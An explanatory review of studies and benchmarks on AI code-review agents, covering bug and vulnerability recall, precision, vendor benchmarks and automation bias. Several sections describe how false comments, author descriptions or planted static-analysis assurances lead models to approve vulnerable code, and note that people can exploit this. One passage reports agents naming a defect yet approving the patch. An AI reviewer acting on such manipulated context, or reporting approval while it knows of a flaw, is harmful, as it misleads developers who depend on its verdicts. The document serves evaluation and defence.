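Yang and colleagues restricted the agents' internet access, but evidently not completely, since Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 pages from a web archive in one task. An AI-assisted audit of the agents' logs found no cheating.

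The benchmark measures recall but not false positives. If the known bug is among an agent's top five findings, the other four don't affect its score, even if they are all wrong or all real bugs that nobody has reported.

### How many bugs the agents found

The table shows how often the known bug was among an agent's top five findings in the open-source tasks.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught | Bugs that reviewers missed | Average | Cost per review |
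|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | $0.24 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July, so the best score rose by 24 points in five months. Part of the gain comes from Opus 5 posting more findings per review, about six on average compared with between two and three for Opus 4.6. If only the first finding counts, the average rises from about 36% to 42%. A team that reads all of Opus 5's findings will catch more bugs than with Opus 4.6, but nobody has measured how many of the extra findings are wrong.

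More computation also raised recall. GPT-5.6 Luna went from about 36% at its lowest effort setting to 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. Asking for a more comprehensive review in the prompt was cheaper. It added 5.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol with little change in cost, but almost nothing for Opus 5, perhaps because its reviews were already long. Setups with several agents added 2.8 points on average and cost 3.7 times as much.

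On the private repositories, recall fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, but that difference explains only a fifth of the drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that large companies' code often requires specialist knowledge that models didn't learn in training. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects' later fixes in training, which would make the public scores too high. Either way, a company with a large private codebase should expect lower recall than the open-source results show.

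Scores also vary between benchmarks of the same type. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has 584 tasks built from bug reports in SWE-Bench, a set of coding problems. The strongest agents tested found about a third of the known defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. Recall therefore depends on the model, how it is run and which bugs are selected.

### Which bugs are harder to find

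Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a task affects the odds of detection when the other features stay the same. The odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, and an odds ratio below 1 means that the feature makes the bug harder to find. The last column below shows how each ratio would change an agent's chance of finding a bug if that chance were otherwise 60%.

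| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger diff (by one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.591 | 47% |
| One more kind of change in the diff, such as tests or settings | 0.795 | 54% |
| A pull request that fixes a bug, compared with one that adds a feature | 0.521 | 44% |
| A usability bug, compared with one that makes a function work wrongly | 0.454 | 41% |
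| A severe bug | 1.906 | 74% |
| A bug that is visible in the diff | 2.621 | 80% |

Programming language and repository size made no significant difference. The result for bug fixes is more surprising, since people often think of a fix as a safe change. Yang and colleagues suspect that the agent focuses more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break. These are associations, so splitting a large pull request in two won't necessarily raise recall by the amount in the table, though Yang and colleagues do recommend splitting up unrelated changes.

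Whether a bug was visible in the diff had the largest effect on detection. In the shop's order page, the diff shows the SQL injection but not the missing ownership check.

*SWR-Bench*, which tested older models, also found that the tool with Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 38% of the changes reviewers had requested when there was one, and 9% when there were five or more. An AI reviewer that has found one problem in a messy pull request has quite possibly missed several others.

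### Opening the right file and missing the bug

Yang and colleagues tracked runs of six leading models to see where reviews go wrong. The agent opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. Agents therefore rarely failed to find the right file, but in almost a quarter of all runs they commented on it without identifying the bug. A comment on a file shows that the agent looked at it, but is weak evidence that the rest of the file is sound.

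The agents sometimes took a claim about the code as proof. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a comment in the code and the pull request's description both stated what a condition should do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a task from Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

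The same thing could happen to the order page if its author added the comment "customers can only open their own orders". The comment might also mislead a human reviewer, and if the AI reviewer then posted nothing, the lack of a warning would seem to confirm the comment. The two reviews would not be independent, because both relied on what the author wrote.

Agents seldom ran the code to test such claims. They spent 75% of their steps reading and searching, and 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code slightly more often, which helped it find a few bugs that the other models missed. In one task, it installed the development tools for a Windows program, built part of the program, and showed that the published version was missing a required file.

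An agent can also describe a bug and still approve the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Claude Haiku, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 of them, and 16 of those reviews correctly named the defect. Anyone who read only the verdict would have missed those warnings.

### Adding an agent to human review

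Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. By construction, human reviewers caught half of the bugs in the benchmark and missed the other half. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the half they missed, so the combined figure is:

50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

The 50% does not measure how good human reviewers are. The paper reports a similar split seen while collecting the bugs, but it could be very different elsewhere. If a team's reviewers already caught 80% of the bugs ever found, the same calculation would give 93%. If they caught 30%, it would give 75%. These figures all leave out bugs that nobody has reported.

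The calculation also assumes that people would still catch everything they caught without the tool. They may read less carefully after an AI reviewer has checked the code, which experiments with people can test.

Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The two rates would be about the same if human and agent mistakes were unrelated, but every model in the table did worse on the bugs that reviewers had missed. Opus 5's 71.9% average is therefore too high an estimate of its chance of catching bugs that a team's own reviewers overlook.

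The overlap is far from complete, however. Human reviewers were better than agents at catching maintainability problems, with an odds ratio of 2.7, and relatively worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. This supports using both, with people spending more of their time on design and maintainability. But people still have reason to look for severe bugs, because the agent missed over a third of the bugs that had got past human reviewers.

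### How many findings are correct

The best independent measurement of precision is a small check in Zhang and colleagues' study. Two annotators with access to the full repository read 92 comments the four tools had posted on six randomly chosen pull requests. They judged 77 (84%) useful, meaning they pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. The rates for individual tools ranged from 78% to 94%. One author works at SonarSource, which makes code analysis tools, but none of the four tools is a SonarSource product.

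This is about five times the best precision in *SWR-Bench*. The tools and models differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably how comments were judged. Zhang and colleagues' annotators assessed each comment on its merits, whereas Zeng and colleagues counted a comment as false unless a past reviewer had made the same point.

The 84% is still only a rough guide. A sensible suggestion to add a test counts as useful even if the code has no fault, so the share of comments that report a real problem is probably lower. The sample is also small. If the 92 comments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to 90%, but they come from only six pull requests, so the real uncertainty is larger.

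*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) found that agents designed to identify every hidden problem can produce many spurious findings along with the real ones. The prompt that raised recall for GPT-5.6 Sol may also have increased its spurious findings.

Some false alarms are debatable. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, most false alarms flagged behaviour that was also present in the project's official fix. In these cases, the reviewer described the code correctly but objected to behaviour the project accepted.

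### Vendors' benchmarks

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish benchmarks too, and their results conflict. *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools* (Lewis, 2026), a report from the research firm Signal65, describes a test of five tools in which CodeRabbit was the "clear leader". CodeRabbit came last among the eight tools compared in DeepSource's *Benchmarks*. The table shows the three tools that appear in both.

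| Tool | Signal65: valid findings | Signal65: precision | DeepSource: recall | DeepSource: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 93 | 95.9% | 22.0% | 100% |
| Cursor BugBot | 71 | 96.0% | 87.8% | 74.2% |
| Greptile | 38 | 86.4% | 57.3% | 85.5% |

CodeRabbit raised few false alarms in both tests, but how much it found differed between them. BugBot had the highest precision of the five tools in Signal65's test and nearly the lowest of the eight in DeepSource's.

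DeepSource, which sells an AI reviewer, ran a benchmark in which its own product came first, with an F1 score of 84.5% against 36.0% for CodeRabbit. The benchmark uses 165 JavaScript and TypeScript diffs and covers only known security vulnerabilities, about half of them already repaired. DeepSource tested CodeRabbit's command-line tool but tested BugBot and Greptile on real pull requests, so CodeRabbit's low recall may not apply to the product most teams use. However, DeepSource published the raw results, and the model that judged them didn't see the tools' names.

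Precision also has a narrow meaning in this test. A tool gets a false positive only if it reports the known vulnerability in the fixed version of the code, so it could post ten wrong comments about other things and still have 100% precision.

Signal65's web page for the study, *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools*, labels it as commissioned research. Signal65's summary sheet is titled *CodeRabbit Evaluating AI Code Review Tools Infographic* (2026), so CodeRabbit very probably paid Signal65, a separate company, for the work. Signal65 also discloses that it does research and consulting for many technology companies, including some that the report covers.

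Signal65's analysts recreated 60 pull requests that had introduced bugs into six open-source projects, ran each tool with its default settings, and graded the findings by hand. Lewis reports all valid findings together but not the share of the 60 original bugs that each tool found, so the study doesn't measure recall.

One grading rule made CodeRabbit's precision look better in comparison with the other tools'. The analysts graded only comments attached to particular lines, which excluded CodeRabbit's most minor remarks because it puts them in a separate menu. Trivial suggestions from the other tools could count as incorrect if they appeared as ordinary comments. The rule fairly reflects what developers see first, and CodeRabbit's lead in critical bugs doesn't depend on it. CodeRabbit found 25, ahead of Qodo Merge with 22 and BugBot with 18, though the analysts decided what counted as critical.

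Even vendors criticize benchmarks run by vendors. In *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*, a Japanese post on CodeRabbit's website, Nakatsugawa (2026) remarks that vendors always come first in their own benchmarks. Qodo, which also sells an AI reviewer, notes in *AI code review benchmarks* that Greptile's test ignores unrelated false positives, and that when Greptile's rival Augment extended the same 50 pull requests, Augment's product came first.

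Nakatsugawa announces that CodeRabbit ranks first, with an F1 score of 51.2%, on Code Review Bench, a public benchmark from the company Martian. Kilo, whose own tool ranked highest among open-source tools, describes it as the first independent benchmark for AI reviewers. The benchmark tracks which comments developers act on in more than 200,000 pull requests, so its results reflect how developers respond to comments as much as whether the tools find bugs.

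A team can avoid some of these problems by testing a tool on the team's own code history, as Yang and colleagues recommend. The team would trace bugs it has already fixed to the pull requests that introduced them, then run the tool on those pull requests. This would measure recall on the team's own code, but someone would still have to read the tool's other findings to learn how many were wrong.

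## Tests on security vulnerabilities

Bacchelli and Bird found that few comments in ordinary code review concern security. A benchmark made from past reviews may therefore contain few security problems, and a tool could miss all of them and still score well.

Whether code is vulnerable can also depend on who can reach it. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), a study of code that GitHub Copilot wrote, points out that a reviewer sometimes needs information from outside the code, and needs some idea of the attacker to call a flaw exploitable. Line 6 of the shop's order page is dangerous because anyone with an account can supply the order number. In a script that staff run on a fixed list of orders, the same line would be bad practice, but an attacker could not exploit it.

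A security test should include both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the same code, which may differ by a single condition. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 187 such pairs of C and C++ functions. Turning on the model's reasoning mode raised the share of vulnerable versions it flagged from 45% to 78%, but the published figures imply that the share of repaired versions it flagged also rose, from about 27% to about 60%. Reasoning mostly made the model flag more code of both kinds, and in both modes it flagged vulnerable code only 18 percentage points more often than repaired code.

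### Copilot in early 2025

In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested Copilot's reviewer during its public preview, which was still running in February 2025. They submitted code with known vulnerabilities as pull requests, let Copilot review it automatically, and compared its comments with the list of known flaws.

| Code | Known vulnerabilities include | Files reviewed | Comments on the first review |
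|---|---|---|---|
| Allsafe, mobile apps | Hard-coded passwords, SQL injection | 117 of 123 | 4, none about a listed vulnerability |
| WebGoat, a training website | SQL injection, cross-site scripting, insecure deserialisation | 1,011 of 1,019 | 1, about a typo |
| Small test case | Cross-site scripting | 6 of 9 | 0 |
| Small test case | SQL injection | 4 of 9 | 2, about spelling |
| Wireshark, a network analysis program | Memory errors, infinite loops | 878 of 898 | 0 |
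| Small test case | A cookie without its security setting | 7 of 11 | 2, about spelling |
| dvws-node, a web service | Injection, missing access checks | 46 of 50 | 0 |

Copilot missed SQL injection, cross-site scripting and insecure deserialisation. In cross-site scripting, a website displays an attacker's text in a way that makes other visitors' browsers run it as code. Insecure deserialisation means rebuilding a program's internal objects from data that an attacker may have altered. Copilot reviewed 2,069 files in all and posted nine comments, none of which named a known vulnerability. A second review of dvws-node produced seven comments. Some mentioned password fields and unsafe input, but none named the vulnerabilities.

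Copilot's review feature also skipped `AndroidManifest.xml`, the file that lists an Android app's permissions, because it didn't support the file type. When Amro and Alalfi gave the same file to Copilot's chat feature, it found vulnerabilities. So at least some of the misses came from how the review feature worked, not from the limits of Copilot's models.

The test has other limits. A pull request with 1,019 files is far larger than a normal change, although Copilot also failed on the three small test cases. All the code was vulnerable, so the test can't measure the false positive rate. Amro and Alalfi name CodeQL as their baseline but don't report its results.

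The study's main limitation is that it tested Copilot as it was in early 2025, although Amro and Alalfi published it at a Canadian AI conference in May 2026. GitHub has since given Copilot access to code beyond the diff and announced that it would work with CodeQL. The study is good evidence that a clean report from Copilot did little to show that code was secure in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about Copilot now.

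### Agents in 2026

The most thorough test of newer models is SecPRBench, described in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind CRBugBench). It uses 265 real changes that each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine large projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. The agent gets the diff, the commit message and the repository, but no hint about the flaw. It can't search the web or see the project's later history.

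Finding the change that introduced a vulnerability is difficult, so the researchers checked their answers. In most cases they ran an input that triggers the flaw on three versions of the program: before the change, after it, and after the repair. An answer passed only if the flaw appeared in the second version and not in the other two. Mechanical checks settled 217 of the cases, and people decided the other 48.

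An agent gets credit for finding a flaw only if it explains what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which condition the code violates. If it identifies the right line but explains the flaw incorrectly, that counts as a miss. The second column below shows recall over all of an agent's findings, and the third shows how often its first finding was the right one. The third column has ranges because the judge did not always record which finding earned the credit.

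| Model | Recall | First finding correct | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | $3.33 |

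The top four models are too close to rank. All four are far better than Copilot was in 2025, though the two tests are too different for a direct comparison. Even with the best models, a developer who reads only the first finding would see the vulnerability about half the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but this seems to have made little difference. When the researchers switched the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5's own results changed on only seven tasks, improving on four and worsening on three.

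Agents found nearly three quarters of the memory-safety flaws, such as using memory the program has already released, but only about half of the logic errors. They found about 70% of vulnerabilities whose cause lay in one file, but under 40% of those whose cause spanned five or more. The size of the change mattered much less.

All eight models missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number missed by all eight, calculated by multiplying their miss rates, would be less than one. A second AI reviewer from another company will therefore tend to miss the same vulnerabilities as the first, and will catch fewer additional ones than you would expect from its recall.

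Yang, Yang and colleagues also tested two products designed for security work. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it posted nothing on more of the changes, and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost. It found six vulnerabilities that no ordinary agent had found, but each review that found one of them contained more than a dozen findings.

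This test can't show which product is the better choice, because SecPRBench doesn't measure precision. Where Codex Security reported nothing, it may have spared developers many false alarms. The repaired versions of the code provide a little evidence about precision, since no agent received credit for reporting the flaw after it was fixed. But Opus 5.5 reported only 13% fewer findings on the repaired versions and Grok only 4% fewer, and over nine in ten of the reviews with any findings still named a file where the flaw had been. Some of those findings may be correct, since the code can have other problems. A tool may therefore keep reporting findings after a team fixes the vulnerability.

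### Right verdict, wrong reason

In 68% of the misses in SecPRBench, the agent commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing at memory that the program would later release. All eight agents commented on the file. Four reported that the program failed to release the memory, nearly the opposite problem, and the three GPT agents reported a logic bug.

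A mistake like this is easy to overlook if the tool gives a verdict. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeRabbit on 31 vulnerable pull requests. They counted a pull request as blocked if CodeRabbit posted a security finding that it rated critical or major. CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16 of those. In the other eight, a developer could fix every finding that blocked the change, merge it, and still ship the vulnerability.

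Most of the gap between the number of pull requests blocked and the number of vulnerabilities identified came from missing checks. In 17 of the pull requests, the code did something wrong, and CodeRabbit blocked 15 and identified the vulnerability in 13. In the other 14, the code lacked a check it needed, and CodeRabbit blocked nine and identified the vulnerability in three. It identified none of the seven vulnerabilities that required evidence from files outside the change.

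Two of the cases closely resemble the shop's order page. In one, a real online shop let customers select an order by its number but didn't check that the order was theirs, so a stranger could change the delivery address. The software's vendor confirmed the flaw. In the other, a user could resume a saved session from someone else's project. CodeRabbit blocked the code change over an unrelated problem with how the page displayed secrets but didn't mention the missing ownership check.

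Studies of single functions find the same problem in the models themselves. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on invented facts or on faulty cause and effect. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) divided models' reasoning into six stages, checked each for contradictions, and found almost the same error rates for correct and incorrect verdicts. A correct verdict is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is sound, and a flaw in the explanation doesn't show that the code is safe. A reviewer who finds such a flaw should reject the explanation but keep looking for a vulnerability.

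### Comparisons with static analysis

Few studies report both correct findings and false alarms for a model and a static analyser on the same code. The table shows results from two that do. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* covers 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C# from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. PRGuard is a reviewer that Chen and colleagues built themselves.

| Test | Tool | Vulnerabilities identified | False alarms |
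|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable pull requests | CodeQL, standard security rules | 0 of 21 | One blocking finding about something else; no figure for repaired code |
| Vulnerable pull requests | CodeRabbit | 16 of 31 | Blocked 0 of 6 repaired versions |
| Vulnerable pull requests | PRGuard with a DeepSeek model | 22 of 31 | Blocked 4 of 50 repaired versions |
| ChatGPT's code | Several static analysers | 56 of 56, by design | Many, but no count |
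| ChatGPT's code | GPT-4.1 | 46 of 56 | No count |
| ChatGPT's code | GPT-5 | 44 of 56 | No count |
| ChatGPT's code | Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 of 56 | No count |

Much of the apparent contradiction between the two tests comes from how the vulnerabilities were chosen. For ChatGPT's code, the researchers ran static analysers first and then checked the warnings by hand, so their list included only vulnerabilities that an analyser had found. The models could get no credit for finding any others. In Chen and colleagues' test, 14 of the 31 vulnerabilities were missing checks, which general rules rarely cover, and CodeQL's standard rules didn't apply to ten of the 31. A team that wrote its own rule about order ownership might do better.

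PRGuard's lead over CodeRabbit is also less impressive than it looks, since it comes entirely from 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities. These were in the test because PRGuard had originally found them, using a different model. PRGuard with DeepSeek identified ten of them and CodeRabbit four. Each tool identified 12 of the other 19.

Neither study shows which kind of tool raises more false alarms. The main bottleneck in checking ChatGPT's code was sorting the analysers' warnings by hand. But the models also reported several types of vulnerability in a file whose only line wrote a message to an error log.

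Published error rates for static analysers are just as hard to use. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) cites several from other sources, including a false positive rate of 36.3% for Checkmarx on a public benchmark and Veracode's claim of under 1.1% on selected company code. Both companies sell static analysers. Such a wide gap is probably due as much to the code tested and the method of counting as to the products.

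A master's thesis by Saher (2026), *AI-Assisted Code Review and Quality Assurance*, compared GPT-5.5, Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with SonarQube, another static analyser. The models had higher accuracy, recall and F1 scores on vulnerabilities. Saher's summary doesn't list precision among the measures on which they did better.

The evidence favours running both a model and an analyser. A model's higher recall on a benchmark isn't enough reason for a team to drop its existing analyser.

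### Claims from searches of whole projects

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software that the maintainers hadn't known about. The Hacker News (2026) names Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF among the affected libraries.

Most of the evidence for the total of 500 vulnerabilities comes from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), either a member of Anthropic's team or an outsider validated each one. TechRadar quotes the company as saying it has begun reporting them and has seen the first patches "land". A patch is some confirmation, because a project's maintainers had to accept it, but the early coverage doesn't include a count of patches. CSIS and other outlets repeated the total without checking it, so their reports are not additional evidence.

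A smaller claim has better outside confirmation. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic employees wrote the account, but Mozilla had to fix the vulnerabilities and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their severity.

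Even if all 500 are real, the total is weak evidence of how well the model would review a pull request. According to SC Media's *Anthropic*, Claude worked in a virtual machine, looked for memory corruption in the latest versions of several projects, and could use fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. A search like this succeeds if it finds a vulnerability anywhere, so it can ignore most of the code, and people can throw out its mistakes before anyone else sees them. A pull request reviewer has to judge a particular change, and finding vulnerabilities elsewhere doesn't make up for missing one there. Developers also see its mistakes.

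To interpret the number of vulnerabilities found, readers also need to know how many of the model's reports were wrong and how many vulnerabilities it missed. False reports especially matter to open-source maintainers, who already receive AI-written reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. Chen and colleagues give more of this information for their own, much smaller search. PRGuard reviewed about 80 past changes and blocked 19. The researchers confirmed 14 of the 19 by reading the code, and 12 by demonstrating an attack. Roughly a quarter of the blocks therefore failed the check, even though the researchers had chosen changes that seemed likely to contain vulnerabilities. They didn't estimate how many vulnerabilities PRGuard missed.

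### Author names and earlier verdicts

AI reviewers such as CodeRabbit and the open-source tool PR-Agent give the model the pull request's title and description as well as the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text changes a model's verdict when the code stays the same.

The tests used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, the repaired version of each, and 2,212 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. Each of eight models judged every function several times, with one sentence of the prompt changed each time. One pair of prompts described the code's author as either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Another pair stressed either the benefit of recognising safe code or the damage from missing vulnerable code. A third included a claim that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

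The table shows, in percentage points, how much the more alarming sentence in each pair changed the results for C and C++. Each cell lists the change in recall, then the change in the false positive rate, which is the share of repaired functions that the model flagged.

| Model | Junior developer, not security engineer | Damage from misses, not benefit of clearing safe code | "VULNERABLE", not "SAFE" |
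|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 / +16.1 | +19.8 / +23.1 | +25.4 / +20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |

In almost every cell, recall and the false positive rate are close. Across all models and prompts, a one-point rise in recall went with a 0.99-point rise in the false positive rate. The sentences changed how often the models flagged code but barely helped them tell vulnerable code from repaired code. Precision stayed between 49% and 55%, and flagging code at random would have given 50%.

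The code author's seniority had little effect on the three commercial models, though GPT 5.2 was slightly more suspicious of the security engineer. The sentence about benefits or damage affected all eight models. Most of that effect came from the benefit version, which lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about damage hardly changed recall. A team that tells its AI reviewer how much false alarms slow everyone down may therefore get fewer false alarms but also fewer real findings.

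The models flagged more repaired code when it was attributed to a junior developer. Shahriar and colleagues argue that extra care with a junior developer's code doesn't explain this, because a closer look at repaired code should find nothing wrong. They also checked nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had flagged only when the code was attributed to a security engineer. GPT 5.2 had named the real vulnerability in two of them, and its explanation was clearly wrong in five.

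The models saw one function at a time and had to explain their answers in ten words or fewer, so an agent with the whole repository may be harder to mislead. But the agents in CRBugBench still approved faulty code because a comment said it was correct. People can also deliberately use misleading context to get vulnerable code past an AI reviewer.

### Reports from static analysis

Liu and Gao studied a more specific kind of context, a static analyser's notes about particular lines. This matters for tools that combine a model with a rule engine, since the model can give the engine's findings too much or too little weight. The full study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions and 11 model configurations from four vendors, with 16,572 reviews in total.

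Some of the notes given to the model were true. Others were false claims that a vulnerable function had a check it was missing, or that a repaired function was missing a check. The code shown to the model was enough to disprove the false notes. Liu and Gao measured the effect of the false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations.

The two configurations that reviewed the functions both without notes and with all the true notes were about two points more accurate with the notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

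False assurances lowered accuracy more than false alarms did. Detection of real vulnerabilities fell from 75% to 64% for the DeepSeek model with reasoning off, and by 19 points for two newer models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. The DeepSeek model cleared more of the repaired functions after a false alarm, up from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it.

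During reviews, the DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. The gap wasn't mainly due to a lack of ability, because when Liu and Gao gave it the claims separately and asked it to check each one, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. In a review, it often accepted an assurance and moved on.

This differs from what Shahriar and colleagues found. A bare verdict such as "VULNERABLE" gives a model no specific claim to check, so it mostly makes the model more likely to flag code. A model can check a claim about a particular line, and the models did so more often when the claim reported a problem. The higher accuracy after false alarms still doesn't prove that the models got better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, because Liu and Gao gave false alarms only about repaired functions. If the alarms simply made the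 models more likely to clear code, the results would be the same.

On the order page, a note that says "the visitor's text reaches the database unchecked on line 7" is fairly safe to give a model, because the model will probably check that line. A note that says "`clean_number` makes this text safe" is riskier. The hints that teams write for AWS's review agent about protections elsewhere in the system are also riskier, and the model may not have the code needed to check them.

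Telling the model to be careful doesn't reliably solve the problem. One of Liu and Gao's prompts presented each assurance as something still to verify, and raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the same prompt raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model checked every note against the code, and the review then received the notes with a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. With Alibaba's qwen-plus, the gain was six percentage points and might have been chance, so teams should test such a step on their own model before adopting it.

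## Experiments with people who receive automated advice

An AI reviewer adds less to human review if people search less carefully when they have it. Reviewers worry about relying too much on AI tools, and experiments can show whether they do.

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly with simulated cockpits and control rooms. More recently, software researchers have run experiments in which developers review code alongside an automated review. Only some of these experiments include advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. Without such advice, an experiment can't measure commission errors, because a developer who accepts every comment has made no mistake.

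### Errors in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simplified flight simulator. The students did a tracking task while watching a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer that monitored the gauges, announced events and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges were always right.

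On a few occasions the computer failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. On other occasions the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

The missed events are omission errors, and the wrong actions are commission errors. The 97% shows that the events were easy to notice, so having the computer must have caused most of the misses. An experiment on code review needs a similar comparison group that works without the tool, to tell whether reviewers missed a bug because of the tool or because the bug was hard to find.

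*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that experts and novices make both kinds of error, as do teams and individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of it to how people divide their attention. Checking the automation competes with a person's other tasks, and people attend less to whatever the automation seems to be handling.

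An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) supports this explanation. People monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. A team may therefore be most likely to miss the mistakes of a tool that has performed steadily for months.

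A developer who reviews code between other tasks is in a similar position, but the percentages do not apply to code review. The students could check a gauge at a glance, while a developer has to read other files or run the program to find out whether the shop's order page shows customers each other's orders. That extra effort may tempt developers to skip the check, although, unlike pilots in flight, they can take an hour over it.

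### False alarms and missed problems

Researchers who study alarms distinguish between compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, carrying on when it is silent. A developer complies with an AI reviewer by acting on its findings, and relies on it by taking a clean report as a sign that the code is fine. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed problems to reduce only reliance.

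In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested how an automated aid's misses and false alarms affect the people using it. They gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task, and the aid helped with the monitoring. An aid that missed problems seemed to affect only reliance, as expected. An aid that raised false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and hurt the students' overall performance more.

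False alarms may thus make a code reviewer quicker to dismiss a correct finding, as happened with FindBugs at Google, where developers lost confidence in the tool. They may also make the reviewer less willing to trust a clean report, which is useful if it leads to a more careful search.

Misses are harder to learn from in code review than in a simulator. By the time someone finds a missed bug, few people will remember the AI's review of the change. Developers can therefore keep relying on a tool that misses many bugs. The risk is greater if a vendor reduces false alarms by posting fewer comments, as Trębacz and colleagues did at OpenAI. Developers may then trust all of the tool's reports more, including the clean ones, even though a clean report is now weaker evidence that the code has no bugs.

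### Reviewing code with a GPT-4 review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment on AI code review. It analyses 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe.

The researchers had added 48 problems to the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and wrong logic. Most were maintainability problems, as earlier studies had found in real reviews. The researchers left out bugs that crash the program, since developers would usually catch those before asking for a review.

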